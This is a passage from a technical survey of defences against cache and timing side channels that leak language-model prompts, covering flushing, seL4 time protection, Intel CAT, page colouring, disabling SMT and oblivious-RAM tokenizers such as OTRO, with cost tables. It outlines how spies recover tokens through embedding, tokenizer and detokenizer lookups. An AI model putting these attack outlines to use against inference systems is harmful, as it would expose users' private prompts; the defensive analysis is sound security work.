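They also found a leak in Ibex, a small processor with its own data-independent timing mode. The mode makes branches take the same time whether or not they are taken, and disables shortcuts in multiplication and division. But if a read or write crosses a boundary between memory words, the processor makes two memory requests instead of one. An attacker who can count the requests could therefore learn something about a secret address, even if the memory system hid the address itself.

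The method mainly requires expert labour, because an engineer has to decide which signals inside the processor carry data and which control its behaviour. This can take less than an hour for a small encryption circuit. The method also requires the processor's design files, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial chips from Intel or Nvidia, though the manufacturers could.

### Making leaky instructions fail

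Another approach is to build a processor that blocks unsafe uses of secrets. *BLACKOUT* (ElAtali, Gülmez and colleagues, 2025) extends CHERI, a processor architecture in which every pointer carries hardware-checked limits on the memory it can access. It adds a type of pointer for secret memory. When the processor loads data through one of these pointers, it marks the register as secret, and the mark spreads to every result computed from that data. If the program uses a marked value in a branch or as an address, the processor stops it with an error.

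BLACKOUT would catch the compiler's version of the table scan, because that version branches on the secret. It would also stop an ordinary tokenizer at its first lookup. It finds leaks but does not repair them, so programmers would still have to write constant-time replacements.

The researchers tested BLACKOUT on five programs, including matrix multiplication, finding the largest number in a list, and a small neural network. The first two are close to operations a language model needs. BLACKOUT made the programs 1.5% slower on average than on standard CHERI, and 23.5% slower than on the same processor with CHERI's protections switched off. It added about 1% to the processor's logic and 5% to its power use.

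These overheads are low, but BLACKOUT's prototype ran at 25 MHz on a reprogrammable chip, and the largest network had only about two million weights. BLACKOUT's threat model also excludes attacks through devices that access memory directly. GPUs normally fetch their inputs this way, so its protection would end when the prompt left the CPU.

### What could be certified today

The table gives a rough judgement of what an independent evaluator could certify with existing tools, assuming an attacker who can observe every branch and memory address.

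| Part of the system | Could it be certified? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layers on a CPU, using open code | Yes | Floating-point timing depends on the processor |
| Table scans and greedy token selection on a CPU | Yes | Each new compilation needs another check |
| Scheduler and memory allocator | Possibly, if they use only lengths and arrival times | Prefix caching and other uses of the text |
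| Kernels in closed GPU libraries | Probably only by the manufacturer | Closed code and no published timing guarantee |
| Ordinary tokenizer and detokenizer | No | They read different entries for different text |
| Content-selected attention and ordinary expert routing | No | They read different data for different text |

The best candidate for a whole-system guarantee is a small dense model that runs entirely on a CPU, with a rewritten tokenizer and detokenizer and no prefix caching. A certificate for this system would apply to one compiled program and a stated range of lengths. To cover instruction timing as well, the certificate would have to specify the processor and its settings, and on a commercial chip the evaluator would have to trust the manufacturer's documentation.

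## Flushing and partitioning the cache

An operating system can protect a program that isn't constant-time by flushing (emptying) the cache between users or by partitioning it. Neither method requires changes to the model's code, so both avoid the problems with compilers and closed libraries. But each works only against certain attackers.

### A flush stops only later attackers

The effect of a flush depends on which caches it empties, when it happens and where the attacker is running. The usual defensive flush empties a core's L1 cache when the operating system switches that core to another program. It does not clear the KV cache, so it does not protect stored prompts.

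Suppose a model on a GPU generates a token every 10 milliseconds, while a CPU program on core 0 does the embedding lookups.

| Time | Event | What the spy learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The program on core 0 reads the embedding row for "positive" | Nothing yet |
| 0.5 ms | A spy on core 1 times a read of the same row | The read is fast, so the token was "positive" |
| 10 ms | The operating system flushes core 0's L1 cache and switches to another program | Nothing new |
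| 10.03 ms | A second spy starts running on core 0 and checks its L1 cache | Nothing, because the cache is empty |

The flush stops the second spy but comes 9.5 milliseconds too late to stop the first. A spy on core 0's other SMT thread could also take its measurements before the flush, and could watch the L1 cache directly. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Time Protection* that flushing only works for hardware that programs use in turns.

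If the second spy shares the model file with the victim, it may still be able to detect the row in L3, because reading from L3 is faster than reading from main memory. Hiding the row would require flushing every cache level.

### Linux's optional L1 flush

Linux can flush the L1 data cache when it switches from a protected program to another. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *L1D Flushing*, the feature is off by default, so an administrator must enable it at boot, and each program must then request it. The feature doesn't protect against a spy on the other SMT thread of the same core, so a program that requests it may only run on cores with SMT turned off. If it ends up on any other core, the kernel sends it an error signal that normally terminates it.

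Torvalds (2021) merged L1d cache flushing into Linux with a note describing it as a stopgap for "truly security paranoid applications". The feature was a response to hardware flaws that let attackers read data directly from L1, not to cache timing attacks. Phoronix's *"Beyond Stupid" Paranoid L1d Cache Flushing Looks Like It Will Try Again* reported that the kernel disables it on processors unaffected by Foreshadow, one of those flaws. Newer Intel chips don't have this flaw, so many of the PCs that people use to run language models can't use the feature.

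### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues tried to close every timing channel between programs, using a small operating system kernel called seL4. Their approach, time protection, flushes resources that programs take turns using and partitions those they use simultaneously. When seL4 switches a core between programs that don't trust each other, it empties the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will branch. It partitions the larger caches by controlling which memory each program receives.

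Two less obvious channels needed their own defences. Programs share the kernel's code, so a spy could use the cache sets that system calls touch to work out which calls another program had made. To prevent this, Ge and colleagues gave each group of programs its own copy of the kernel. The flush also leaks information, because the processor must first write any modified data back to memory, which takes longer if the previous program modified more data. The kernel therefore always waits until a fixed time has passed, which was 58.8 microseconds on the Intel machine.

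The table shows the costs on two processors. The first two rows include the time a program loses afterwards while it refills the cache.

| Operation | Intel Haswell | Arm Cortex-A9 |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing the L1 caches | 26.6 µs | 44.5 µs |
| Flushing all caches | 520 µs | 1,150 µs |
| Switching programs, unprotected | 0.2–0.5 µs | 0.7–1.6 µs |
| Switching programs with time protection, before the fixed wait | 30 µs | 27–31 µs |
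| Switching programs with a full flush | 271 µs | 414 µs |

Most of the time spent flushing the L1 caches on the Intel chip is avoidable. The chip had no instruction for emptying only the L1 caches, so the kernel read through a block of memory as large as the data cache, then executed a long chain of jumps to replace the contents of the instruction cache. Flushing the data cache took less than 0.5 microseconds, and the processor spent the rest of the time recovering from mispredicted jumps.

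To test the protection, Ge and colleagues had one program deliberately signal to another through each piece of hardware. This is easier than spying on a program that isn't cooperating, so a defence that stops it should also stop real attacks. On the Intel machine, the L1 data cache carried 4 bits per measurement before time protection was added, and afterwards any signal was indistinguishable from noise. The L2 cache still carried 0.05 bits, down from 2.7, apparently because the prefetcher kept a record of earlier accesses that the kernel couldn't erase.

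*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) presents a formal model of time protection, designed to connect with existing proofs that seL4 doesn't leak information through stored data. Any proof of time protection depends on hardware that provides a way to reset everything that affects timing.

### A reset instruction for RISC-V

Commercial processors lacked such a reset, so Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added one to a simple open-source RISC-V core in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*. They began with the caches, TLBs and branch predictors, then found smaller components that could also affect timing, such as the random number generator that decides which cache line to evict. Their preferred design therefore clears everything in the core by default and keeps only the state that programs need to continue running.

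The reset took about 3,000 cycles with an L1 cache that sends every write to the next level immediately, and 21,000 with one that delays them. At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches per second, the overheads are 0.3% and 2.1%.

Faster processors are harder to reset because they constantly move a program's values between physical registers. The table that records where each value is can leak information through timing, but clearing it would lose the program's data. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) solved this on a commercial RISC-V design by having software copy the registers to memory before the reset and restore them afterwards. With a switch every 10 million cycles, a set of scientific programs ran 1.0% slower on average, and none slowed by as much as 1.6%.

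Both projects assume that the attacker and victim take turns on one core, and neither tested a language model. The low overheads are still relevant to inference because they depend mainly on how often the core switches programs.

### Flushing after every token

An inference program could also request a flush after each token, without waiting for the operating system to switch programs. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 4 GB, a CPU that reads 50 GB per second from memory needs at least 80 milliseconds per token, because it has to read all the weights each time. Based on the Haswell figures, flushing L1 once per token would add 0.03% to this time, and flushing every cache would add 0.65%.

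Flushing probably slows the model by less than 0.65%. Refilling the caches accounts for about half of that figure, but the weights are 500 times the size of Haswell's 8 MB L3 cache, so they displace most of its contents during every token anyway. Other programs would slow down more, since emptying L3 also discards their data. If the model ran on a GPU and produced a token every 10 milliseconds, a full flush would take 5.2% of the time between tokens.

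However, a spy can probe throughout the 10 milliseconds. A single thread needs about that long to check every row of Llama 3.2's embedding table, but the 15 threads in the attack by Gao and colleagues could do it in about 0.64 milliseconds. They would therefore have about 15 chances to see a row before a flush at the end of the token removed it.

Flushing more often might not be enough. When the model runs on a CPU, reading its weights continually pushes other data out of the cache, much as flushing does. At 50 GB per second, the weights would take about 0.7 milliseconds to fill the 36 MB L3 cache of the Core i9-13900K that Gao and colleagues used. Yet all ten programs they tested still leaked when the model ran on the CPU.

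A more precise approach would be to flush each embedding row immediately after reading it. x86 processors let ordinary programs do this. If the row stayed in the cache for one microsecond, a spy that checked it every 640 microseconds would catch only about one lookup in 640. But a spy interested in just ten tokens, such as the names of particular illnesses, could check each one every 0.75 microseconds and catch most of their lookups.

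This approach also fails against Prime+Probe. When the victim reads its row, the row displaces some of the spy's data from the cache, and flushing the row afterwards doesn't put that data back. There appear to be no published tests of this defence on a language model.

### Intel's Cache Allocation Technology

Partitioning can protect a program from spies that run at the same time. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), available mainly on server processors, reserves some of the places in each L3 set for particular programs. If a set has 16 places, a model might get eight and all other programs the remaining eight. The spy's data and the model's data then can't displace each other, which blocks ordinary Prime+Probe attacks through L3.

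CAT does not appear to stop Flush+Reload, although Gao and colleagues suggest that it would. CAT restricts where a program can put new data, but the program can still get a hit anywhere in the cache, as the Intel engineer Chatre explains in *Introducing Cache Pseudo Locking to Reduce Memory Access Latency*. A spy that shares the model file therefore still gets a fast read after the model loads an embedding row into its own part of the cache. DAWG, a proposed processor design described in Dark Reading's *MIT Researchers Have a DAWG in the Fight Against Spectre & Meltdown*, closes this gap by blocking hits on another program's part of the cache.

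CAT doesn't fully stop attacks that work without shared memory either. On many Intel server chips, L3 doesn't hold a copy of everything in the cores' private caches, so the processor keeps a directory of which lines those caches contain. When the processor removes a directory entry to make room for another, it must also evict the corresponding line from the private cache. An attacker on another core can use this to evict the victim's data and then detect when the victim loads it again.

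Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Intel's CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology*, show that this attack works between two virtual machines even with CAT enabled, because CAT doesn't divide the directory. They conclude that CAT is useful for performance but not for security, and report that Intel confirmed their findings.

CAT also provides very few partitions. *CATalyst* (2016) worked around this by using CAT to lock sensitive data in L3. According to a patch on the Linux Kernel Mailing List, software can load data into a reserved part of the cache that no program can fill afterwards, so later reads always hit. Llama 3.2's tokenizer table, at about 8.9 MB, could fit in a large server cache, but its 1.05 GB embedding table could not. Locking data in L3 would also not stop attacks on L1.

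### Page colouring

An operating system can partition a cache without special hardware by choosing which pages of physical memory to give each program. A page's physical address determines which group of cache sets it can occupy, and this group is called the page's colour. A cache of size *S* with *w* places per set and pages of size *P* has *S*/(*wP*) colours. Haswell's 256 KB L2 cache has eight places per set, so with 4 KB pages it has 262,144/(8 × 4,096) = 8 colours. Its 32 KB L1 data cache also has eight places per set, but it has only one colour, so it can't be partitioned this way.

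Ge and colleagues tested colouring against a published attack on GnuPG, an encryption program, in which a spy on another core recovered a secret key through the L3 cache. With colouring, the spy could no longer detect any of the victim's activity. Most of the scientific programs they ran on the Intel machine slowed down by less than 2% when limited to half of the colours. Decoding on a CPU might slow down even less, since most of the weights don't stay in the cache from one token to the next.

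Strict colouring also prevents Flush+Reload, because programs with different colours can't share physical pages. Each would need its own copy of the model file and any shared libraries, so memory use would increase.

Large pages are an obstacle to colouring. Programs that use gigabytes of memory often run faster with 2 MB pages, but each one spans the addresses of 512 small pages and so contains all eight of Haswell's L2 colours. Kostas, Gizopoulos and Karakostas (2026), in *Colored Huge Pages*, propose hardware and software changes to make colouring work with large pages.

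Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* describes a prototype that isolates virtual machines on an AMD server processor made of several smaller chips, or chiplets. Giving each virtual machine its own chiplets and memory channel reduced performance by less than 2%. Assigning only chiplets, and colouring the memory in 2 MB pages, reduced it by up to 4%. According to *Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs*, the design also divides the coherence directories that CAT leaves shared. Microsoft had to reverse-engineer the processor to work out the colours, and says this approach is incomplete and impractical for a cloud with many types of processor.

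### Turning off SMT

Turning off SMT stops the detokenizer attack by Weiss and colleagues, because the spy can no longer run on the victim's core at the same time as the model. It should also stop MoEcho's cache occupancy attack for the same reason. It has no effect on Flush+Reload attacks from other cores.

Weiss and colleagues say that turning off SMT can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. This figure comes from a 2019 article on the hardware site TechSpot, not from tests on language models. It may be too high for language models, because generating tokens on a CPU usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on the number of threads, and a GPU often does most of the computation.

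A less drastic option is to let only programs that trust each other share a core. Microsoft says Azure does this for virtual machines and also flushes the core's internal state. On a desktop PC, the operating system would need to identify the model and, say, an editor plug-in as programs that shouldn't trust each other, even though the same person runs both.

### Giving the model its own memory

Gao and colleagues' spy can share the embedding table because llama.cpp maps the model file into its memory. If llama.cpp makes a private copy instead, Flush+Reload on the table no longer works. A private copy would also stop Adiletta and Sunar's attack and the MoEcho attack that times the loading of experts' pages.

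In Gao and colleagues' tests, making a private copy slowed loading by 17% and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies of the program ran for different users. Someone running one model for personal use would mostly avoid the extra memory use, and the slower loading would affect only the start of a session, so this defence has one of the lowest overheads on a PC. However, some operating systems merge identical pages to save memory, which could make the copy shared again.

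Gao and colleagues prefer to let only approved programs share the model file, but say that local inference software doesn't yet offer this. In *A Software Approach to Defeating Side Channels in Last-Level Caches*, Zhou, Reiter and Zhang (2016) took a more general approach. They modified Linux to stop programs that don't trust each other from sharing L3 cache lines. Their system also limits which pages can be in the cache, to defend against Prime+Probe.

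An attacker without shared memory could try Prime+Probe on the embedding table, but this would be much harder. An 8 KB row covers 128 cache lines, so reading any row touches each of the 64 sets in a typical L1 cache exactly twice, and every token produces the same pattern. The attacker could learn more from a larger cache, but many rows would still share each set. The attacker would also have to locate the rows in physical memory. Weiss and colleagues' attack targets the detokenizer, whose entries are much smaller, so it works without access to the model file.

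### Cache tags for encrypted virtual machines

None of these measures helps much against a malicious host, because the host controls the operating system or hypervisor that would apply them. Hardware would have to enforce the separation instead.

The attack by Hornetz and colleagues relies partly on a flaw in how Intel's TDX handles cached data. Each confidential virtual machine has its own encryption key. If the host reads the machine's memory with a different key, it gets only zeros, but the time the read takes reveals whether the virtual machine had recently used the corresponding cache line. The timing varies because the cache can't hold two copies of the same address under different keys, so the processor has to evict one to load the other.

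Hornetz and colleagues propose adding the key's identity to the tag that identifies each cache line. The two copies could then exist side by side, and the host's read would no longer reveal anything about the virtual machine's copy. Alternatively, the processor could always treat such reads as misses, or raise an error. Both options require new processors, and the researchers have not tested either.

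The host could still use Prime+Probe, since both copies would compete for places in the same cache set. It could also keep blocking memory pages, which narrows each tokenizer lookup to about 59 tokens. To stop this, Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting a virtual machine mark some pages as permanently accessible, which TDX doesn't currently allow.

### Protection against the three main attacks

The table shows how each measure would affect the attacks on the embedding table, detokenizer and tokenizer.

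| Measure | Gao and colleagues: embedding | Weiss and colleagues: detokenizer | Hornetz and colleagues: tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 flush when switching programs | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| CAT | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Strict page colouring | Stops it | Removes the shared code used for timing, but not the L1 leak | No protection |
| Turning off SMT | No protection | Stops it | No protection |
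| Private copy of the model | Stops it | No protection | No protection |
| Key-aware cache tags | No protection | No protection | Removes one way of identifying cache lines |

On a PC, keeping a private copy of the model and turning off SMT would together stop both attacks by unprivileged programs. A cloud customer who doesn't trust the host would instead have to change the tokenizer so that the addresses it reads don't reveal the prompt.

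## Hiding which table entry is read

A tokenizer can use oblivious access to keep its table reads from revealing the prompt. The reads an attacker can observe then have the same probability distribution whichever entry the program needs, though the attacker can still count them. *TENNOR*'s definition of an oblivious computation amounts to the equal-length test applied to memory addresses.

Many simpler defences make a trace harder to interpret without meeting this definition. Suppose a tokenizer hides each real lookup among nine dummy lookups, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. A spy sees ten entries and doesn't know which one is real. But a chat server tokenizes the whole conversation again at every turn, so at the next turn the spy sees the same lookup with nine new dummies. The chance that any dummy appears both times is about 81/128,256, or 0.06%, so an entry that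 appears in both sets is almost certainly the real one.

### Shuffling the detokenizer's table

Occasional shuffling has a similar weakness. Weiss and colleagues considered moving the detokenizer's entries around in memory while the program runs, so that an attacker's record of which token touches which cache set goes out of date. They did not test this, but they expect it to make their attack harder without closing the leak, because the attacker can send new calibration prompts after each shuffle.

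In their measurements, an attacker who asked the model to repeat chosen tokens reached a success rate above 55% with 250 prompts sent over about six minutes, close to the 57.5% achieved with unlimited calibration. An attacker who sent only ordinary-looking prompts needed about 7,650, over roughly three hours, to reach 53%. Shuffling once an hour would therefore hinder the second attacker but leave the first about 54 minutes of useful spying in every hour.

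Shuffling every minute would be more effective, but a model producing 100 tokens per second would still make 6,000 lookups between shuffles. A repeated token would read the same location each time, so an attacker could treat the trace as a substitution cipher and guess that the most frequent pattern belongs to a comma or "the". It's unclear whether this would work with readings as faint as those of Weiss and colleagues, but a host that can observe exact cache lines would have a much better chance.

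A random layout at startup is not enough either. Hugging Face's tokenizer library already chooses a random hash seed each time it starts, and the detokenizer attack still worked against it. Hornetz and colleagues say a secret, random hash function would force an attacker to recover the secret before repeating their tokenizer attack. They call this an incomplete solution because other attacks may not require the full layout.

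### Reading the whole table

The simplest oblivious method is the masked scan, which reads every entry at every lookup. In *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) used a server with eight channels of DDR4-3200 memory, which can deliver 25.6 GB per second each, or 204.8 GB per second in total. At that rate, scanning a 1.05 GB embedding table takes at least 5.1 milliseconds per token.

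Real scans can be far slower than memory bandwidth allows. Scanning GPT-2 Medium's embedding table of about 206 MB would take 1 millisecond at full bandwidth, but Umar and colleagues found that it added 19.9 milliseconds to each output token. The added time hardly changed when the model generated tokens for 12 users at once, probably because each of the program's 16 threads scanned the table for a different token. If so, a single thread read about 10 GB per second and would take about 100 milliseconds to scan a 1.05 GB table.

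One scan can serve a batch of tokens from different users, or all the tokens of one prompt during prefill. Suppose three users need rows 2, 0 and 2 of a four-row table. The program reads rows 0 to 3 once each and compares each row's number with all three requests. It uses masks to copy row 0 into the second user's output and row 2 into the first and third users' outputs.

With 32 users, sharing a scan of the 1.05 GB table would reduce memory traffic from 1.05 GB per token to 33 MB, which would take 0.16 milliseconds to read at full bandwidth. The masking work per token would not shrink, because each of the table's 16.4 million cache lines would need 32 masked copies, one for each user. If every core made one copy per cycle, 28 cores at 3.5 GHz would need about 5.4 milliseconds to make the copies for all 32 users, roughly as long as reading the table once from memory. Larger batches would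 therefore save little more time per token.

*SGX Contact Discovery* (2021) describes how the messaging app Signal used a batched scan to tell users which of their contacts had accounts, without learning who those contacts were. The server collected a batch of requests in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects from the operating system, and built an oblivious hash table of the contacts. It then compared every registered user with the contacts in that table and wrote a result whether or not there was a match.

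Such a scan takes less computation per request as the batch grows, but more as the number of users grows. According to *EnigMap* (Tinoco, Gao and Shi, 2023), Signal's scan required 500 servers. After Signal switched to Path ORAM in 2022, it needed six. Path ORAM's overhead grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of users.

### Tree ORAM

Oblivious random access memory (ORAM) avoids reading the whole table by moving entries, so that repeated lookups of the same entry access different memory locations. Path ORAM arranges the entries in a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for a few entries, and dummy entries fill the empty slots. The program assigns every entry to a random leaf and keeps it somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. A position map records the assignments, and a small storage area called the stash holds entries that don't currently fit in the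 tree.

Rajat, Wang and Annavaram (2021), in *LAORAM*, divide an access into five steps:

1. Find the entry's leaf in the position map.
2. Read every bucket on the path from the root to that leaf, and put the entries in the stash.
3. Use the entry.
4. Assign the entry to a new random leaf and update the position map.
5. Write as many entries as possible from the stash back to the path, and fill the gaps with dummies.

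Suppose the tree has eight leaves and the program has assigned the entry for "positive" to leaf 3. When the program looks up "positive", the attacker sees it read and rewrite the path to leaf 3. The program then assigns the entry to a randomly chosen leaf, in this case leaf 6, so the next lookup of "positive" uses the path to leaf 6. A lookup of "negative" would also have used the path to a random leaf, so the attacker can't tell whether the program looked up the same word twice.

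This version assumes that the attacker can't observe the position map or stash. In a cache attack, the attacker can monitor the memory that holds both, so the program has to access them obliviously too. It can scan the stash, but the position map has one item for every entry in the table. Programs usually store the map in a smaller ORAM, which has its own smaller map, and repeat this until the last map is short enough to scan. Umar and colleagues made each level 16 times smaller, which for 128,256 entries would give maps of 8,016 and then 501 blocks.

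They also tested Circuit ORAM, a variant that moves only the wanted entry into the stash and then rearranges the entries on two further paths. It transfers more data than Path ORAM, but its stash held only ten entries in their setup, compared with 150 for Path ORAM, so it is much faster when the program has to scan the stash.

### Square-root ORAM

Square-root ORAM reads less at each lookup but periodically rebuilds the whole table. The program adds √*N* dummy entries to a table of *N* entries and arranges them all in a secret random order. At each lookup, it scans a stash of entries it has used since the last rebuild. If the entry it needs isn't there, it reads the entry from the main table and adds it to the stash. If the entry is already in the stash, it reads an unused dummy from the main table instead.

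With nine entries, the table has three dummies and allows three lookups between rebuilds. If the program looks up entries 5, 5 and 2, it reads entry 5, a dummy and entry 2. If it looks up entries 1, 4 and 7, it reads those three entries. In both cases, the attacker sees three scans of the stash and three reads from different random places. The program then reshuffles the table with a sorting algorithm that makes the same comparisons whatever the data.

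The table compares the three methods for 128,256 entries, assuming that each bucket in the tree holds four.

| Method | Entries read from the main table per lookup | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 128,256 | None |
| Path ORAM | About 72, all of which it writes back | Position map lookups and a stash scan |
| Square-root ORAM | 1 | A stash scan at each lookup and a full reshuffle every 358 lookups |

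Square-root ORAM doesn't need a position map because it calculates an entry's place from a secret key. Its main disadvantage is the reshuffle, which takes time proportional to *N* log² *N*.

### Protecting or replacing the embedding lookup

Umar and colleagues also tested computing a token's vector without a table. Deep hash embedding (DHE), which other researchers developed to save memory, puts the token's number *x* through *k* formulas of the form ((*ax* + *b*) mod *p*) mod *m*, each with its own *a* and *b*. It scales the *k* results to between −1 and 1 and feeds them into a small neural network, which outputs the vector. The program reads the same weights for every token, so there is no table entry to hide.

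The table compares the methods' times in milliseconds on GPT-2 Medium, running on a CPU inside an enclave with 256-token prompts.

| Method | Prefill, 1 user | Output step, 1 user | Output step, 12 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup | 183.7 | 37.2 | 117.6 |
| Full scan | 534.7 | 57.1 | 139.6 |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 | 268.7 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 | 126.9 |
| DHE | 190.0 | 38.9 | 118.9 |

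Circuit ORAM slowed decoding by 4% for one user, but prefill by 37%. Each ORAM lookup changes the tree, so the program has to process the prompt's tokens one at a time. DHE, which can process them together, slowed prefill by 3%.

Rajat and colleagues made Path ORAM about five times faster by placing entries that the program will soon read together on the same path. This works in training, where the upcoming examples are known, but during decoding the next token isn't known in advance.

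An operator can't simply add DHE to a finished model, because Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune the whole of GPT-2 Medium to get good results. Even then, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was slightly worse, at 15.0 compared with 14.6. DHE's formulas also use remainder operations, which can take longer for some numbers on some processors. The researchers' threat model covers memory accesses and branches but not the timing of individual instructions.

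It's also unclear how well DHE would work for larger models. Its network added 56 MB to GPT-2 Medium, while ORAM increased the embedding table from 196 to 514 MB. If the network grew in proportion for a model with 4,096-number embeddings, it would have about 235 million weights, or 470 MB at two bytes each. The program would have to read all of them for every output token, which would take 2.3 milliseconds at 204.8 GB per second. This is less than half the time a full scan takes, but probably much longer than Circuit ORAM takes.

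### Is an oblivious tokenizer fast enough?

None of these embedding methods protects the tokenizer. Umar and colleagues assumed users would tokenize their prompts on their own devices. Hornetz and colleagues tried to protect tokenization on the server with an oblivious map, which uses ORAM to look up a string's token number.

In a test on 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles, an existing oblivious map loaded with Llama 3.2's vocabulary took between 53 and 369 times as long as the standard C++ hash map, depending on the maximum string length. The researchers who ran the test still call the overhead acceptable, because each token takes only microseconds and, for short prompts, running the model takes much longer than the lookups.

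The oblivious map needs strings of a fixed size, and the longest token in the vocabulary is 128 bytes long. A limit of 16 bytes would exclude only 0.045% of the tokens in the Wikipedia text, but a limit of eight bytes would exclude 10%. The tokenizer would have to split the excluded tokens differently, so the model would receive unusual input.

Lee and colleagues cite the same range, 53 to 369 times, as the slowdown on the tokenizer path and call the defence impractical. They attribute this verdict to Hornetz and colleagues, who concluded the opposite. But the benchmark measured only the conversion of tokens to numbers, on a desktop processor outside a confidential virtual machine. It didn't measure a complete tokenizer or the time to first token (TTFT). Hornetz and colleagues' own verdict has the same limitation, because they took the model's running time from published llama.cpp benchmarks.

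Lee and colleagues found that adding Circuit ORAM to Hugging Face's tokenizer library made Llama 3.1's tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Tokenization normally takes 4% to 10% of the time to first token (TTFT). At 10%, this slowdown would make TTFT 0.9 + 0.1 × 19.3 = 2.8 times as long. The measured increase averaged 3.1 times across models and prompt lengths, with a worst case of 5.1 times for Gemma 3 4B.

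The two verdicts make sense for prompts of different lengths. Llama 3.1's tokenizer makes about 17.7 lookups per word. If each lookup took 5 microseconds, a 20-word question would need 1.8 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. A 4,000-word document would need 354 milliseconds, longer than the 241 milliseconds an unprotected server takes to produce its first token.

Lookups for different users can't change the same tree at once, which also limits throughput on a busy server. With 4,000-word prompts, Lee and colleagues' version of the Hornetz design completed about 0.85 requests per second however many arrived, while an unprotected server completed up to 4.45.

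### Rebuilding tables in the background

Lee and colleagues' own system, OTRO, uses square-root ORAM. In their tests, its lookups alone made the tokenizer 3.6 times slower and added 18% to the time to first token. With rebuilds included, the tokenizer was 114.1 times slower, so they designed OTRO to rebuild in the background.

OTRO keeps many copies, called replicas, of a tokenizer's tables, each in its own secret random order. One replica handles a fixed number of lookups, then the next takes over while a background thread reshuffles the first. This works because the tables never change while the server is running. If the program wrote to them, it would have to keep all the replicas consistent.

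Each lookup has four steps:

1. The program hashes a string, or a pair of token numbers, to get a bucket number. It does this entirely in the processor's registers, so the calculation leaves no trace in the cache.
2. It uses the replica's secret key to turn the bucket number into a place in the shuffled table, again in registers.
3. It scans the stash, then reads either that place or an unused dummy.
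4. It searches all 16 entries in the bucket for the one it needs.

The vocabulary and the merge table share buckets, so an observer can't tell which one the program is using. The program switches replicas after a fixed number of lookups, so the timing of the switch depends only on the lookup count.

Lee and colleagues give a proof that any two runs with the same number of lookups produce indistinguishable sequences of cache-line accesses. One step of the proof treats the locations read as independent, which isn't quite right because the program never reads the same location twice between rebuilds. The conclusion still holds, since the attacker sees a random sequence of locations not yet read since the last rebuild, whatever the text.

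OTRO also uses a larger stash, with 16,000 entries instead of the 639 that would be standard for Llama 3.1's tables, so each replica needs rebuilding only one twenty-fifth as often. Scanning the larger stash takes about 2 microseconds.

Even so, a 100,000-word prompt needs 1.77 million lookups, enough to use up 111 replicas. OTRO avoids storing that many by tokenizing the prompt in chunks of 1,024 words for Llama 3.1 8B. While the GPU runs prefill on one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and rebuilds used replicas.

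The number of replicas then depends on how fast the GPU works. Llama 3.1 8B can process 25,000 tokens per second during prefill, and each token needs 15.5 lookups. At 16,000 lookups per replica, this uses up 24.2 replicas per second. The server could rebuild 28 per second, so it could keep up. Lee and colleagues calculated that 29 replicas would be enough.

### Time to first token by prompt length

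With 2,000-word prompts, OTRO made the time to first token 1.8 to 2.1 times as long for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With 100,000-word prompts, the time to first token was shorter than on the unprotected server, by 2.4% for Llama and Qwen3 and by 4.1% for Gemma.

A rough calculation explains the difference. Lee and colleagues' measurements imply that OTRO can make about 280,000 lookups per second for Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the time the lookups would take at that rate with the measured TTFT of the unprotected server.

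| Prompt length | Unprotected TTFT (measured) | OTRO's lookups (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| 4,000 words | 0.24 s | 0.25 s |
| 8,000 words | 0.49 s | 0.51 s |
| 16,000 words | 0.87 s | 1.01 s |
| 32,000 words | 2.71 s | 2.02 s |
| 64,000 words | 7.70 s | 4.05 s |
| 100,000 words | 15.85 s | 6.32 s |

Prefill can hide the time the lookups take only if they finish faster than prefill does. By this estimate, that first happens at a prompt length somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 words, because attention makes prefill time grow faster than prompt length. A 2,000-word prompt also has only two chunks, so the GPU can't start until about half of the tokenization is done.

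OTRO is slightly faster than the unprotected server on very long prompts because it overlaps tokenization with prefill. The unprotected server tokenized the whole prompt before starting prefill, and tokenization took about 4% of TTFT for a 100,000-word prompt. If it had also worked in chunks, it would probably have been slightly faster than OTRO. Lee and colleagues also turned off the tokenizer's cache of recent merges on both servers, because its hits and misses depend on the text. Their comparison therefore excludes any speed a normal server would lose by giving up that cache.

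The defence also delayed responses to shorter prompts when many users shared the server. With 4,000-word prompts arriving at four per second, 99% of requests got their first token within 2.27 seconds on the protected server, compared with 1.78 seconds on the unprotected one. At eight requests per second, the difference was only 4.4%, but both servers were overloaded and these times exceeded 17 seconds. The defence reduced the maximum number of requests the server could handle per second by less than 2%.

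The detokenizer was easier to protect because it makes only one lookup per output token, and tokens are tens of milliseconds apart. Lee and colleagues used Circuit ORAM and gave every entry the same size, so that the number of cache lines read wouldn't reveal the length of the token's text. The time between tokens stayed within 1% of normal in single-request tests, and memory use rose by 50 to 68 MB. The same method should stop the attack by Weiss and colleagues on a PC, although this appears untested.

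### Why OTRO was too slow for Gemma 3 4B

For Gemma 3 4B, time to first token was still 1.4 to 1.9 times as long with prompts of more than 16,000 words. Lee and colleagues attribute this to slow rebuilding. The model is small, so the GPU could use up 48.1 replicas per second, but the server could rebuild only 13.6.

The lookups also appear to be too slow. At the rate Lee and colleagues measured, OTRO could produce about 16,800 tokens per second for Gemma, but the GPU could process 47,600. Faster rebuilding alone would not close this gap. Faster GPUs could cause the same problem for larger models unless tokenization also speeds up.

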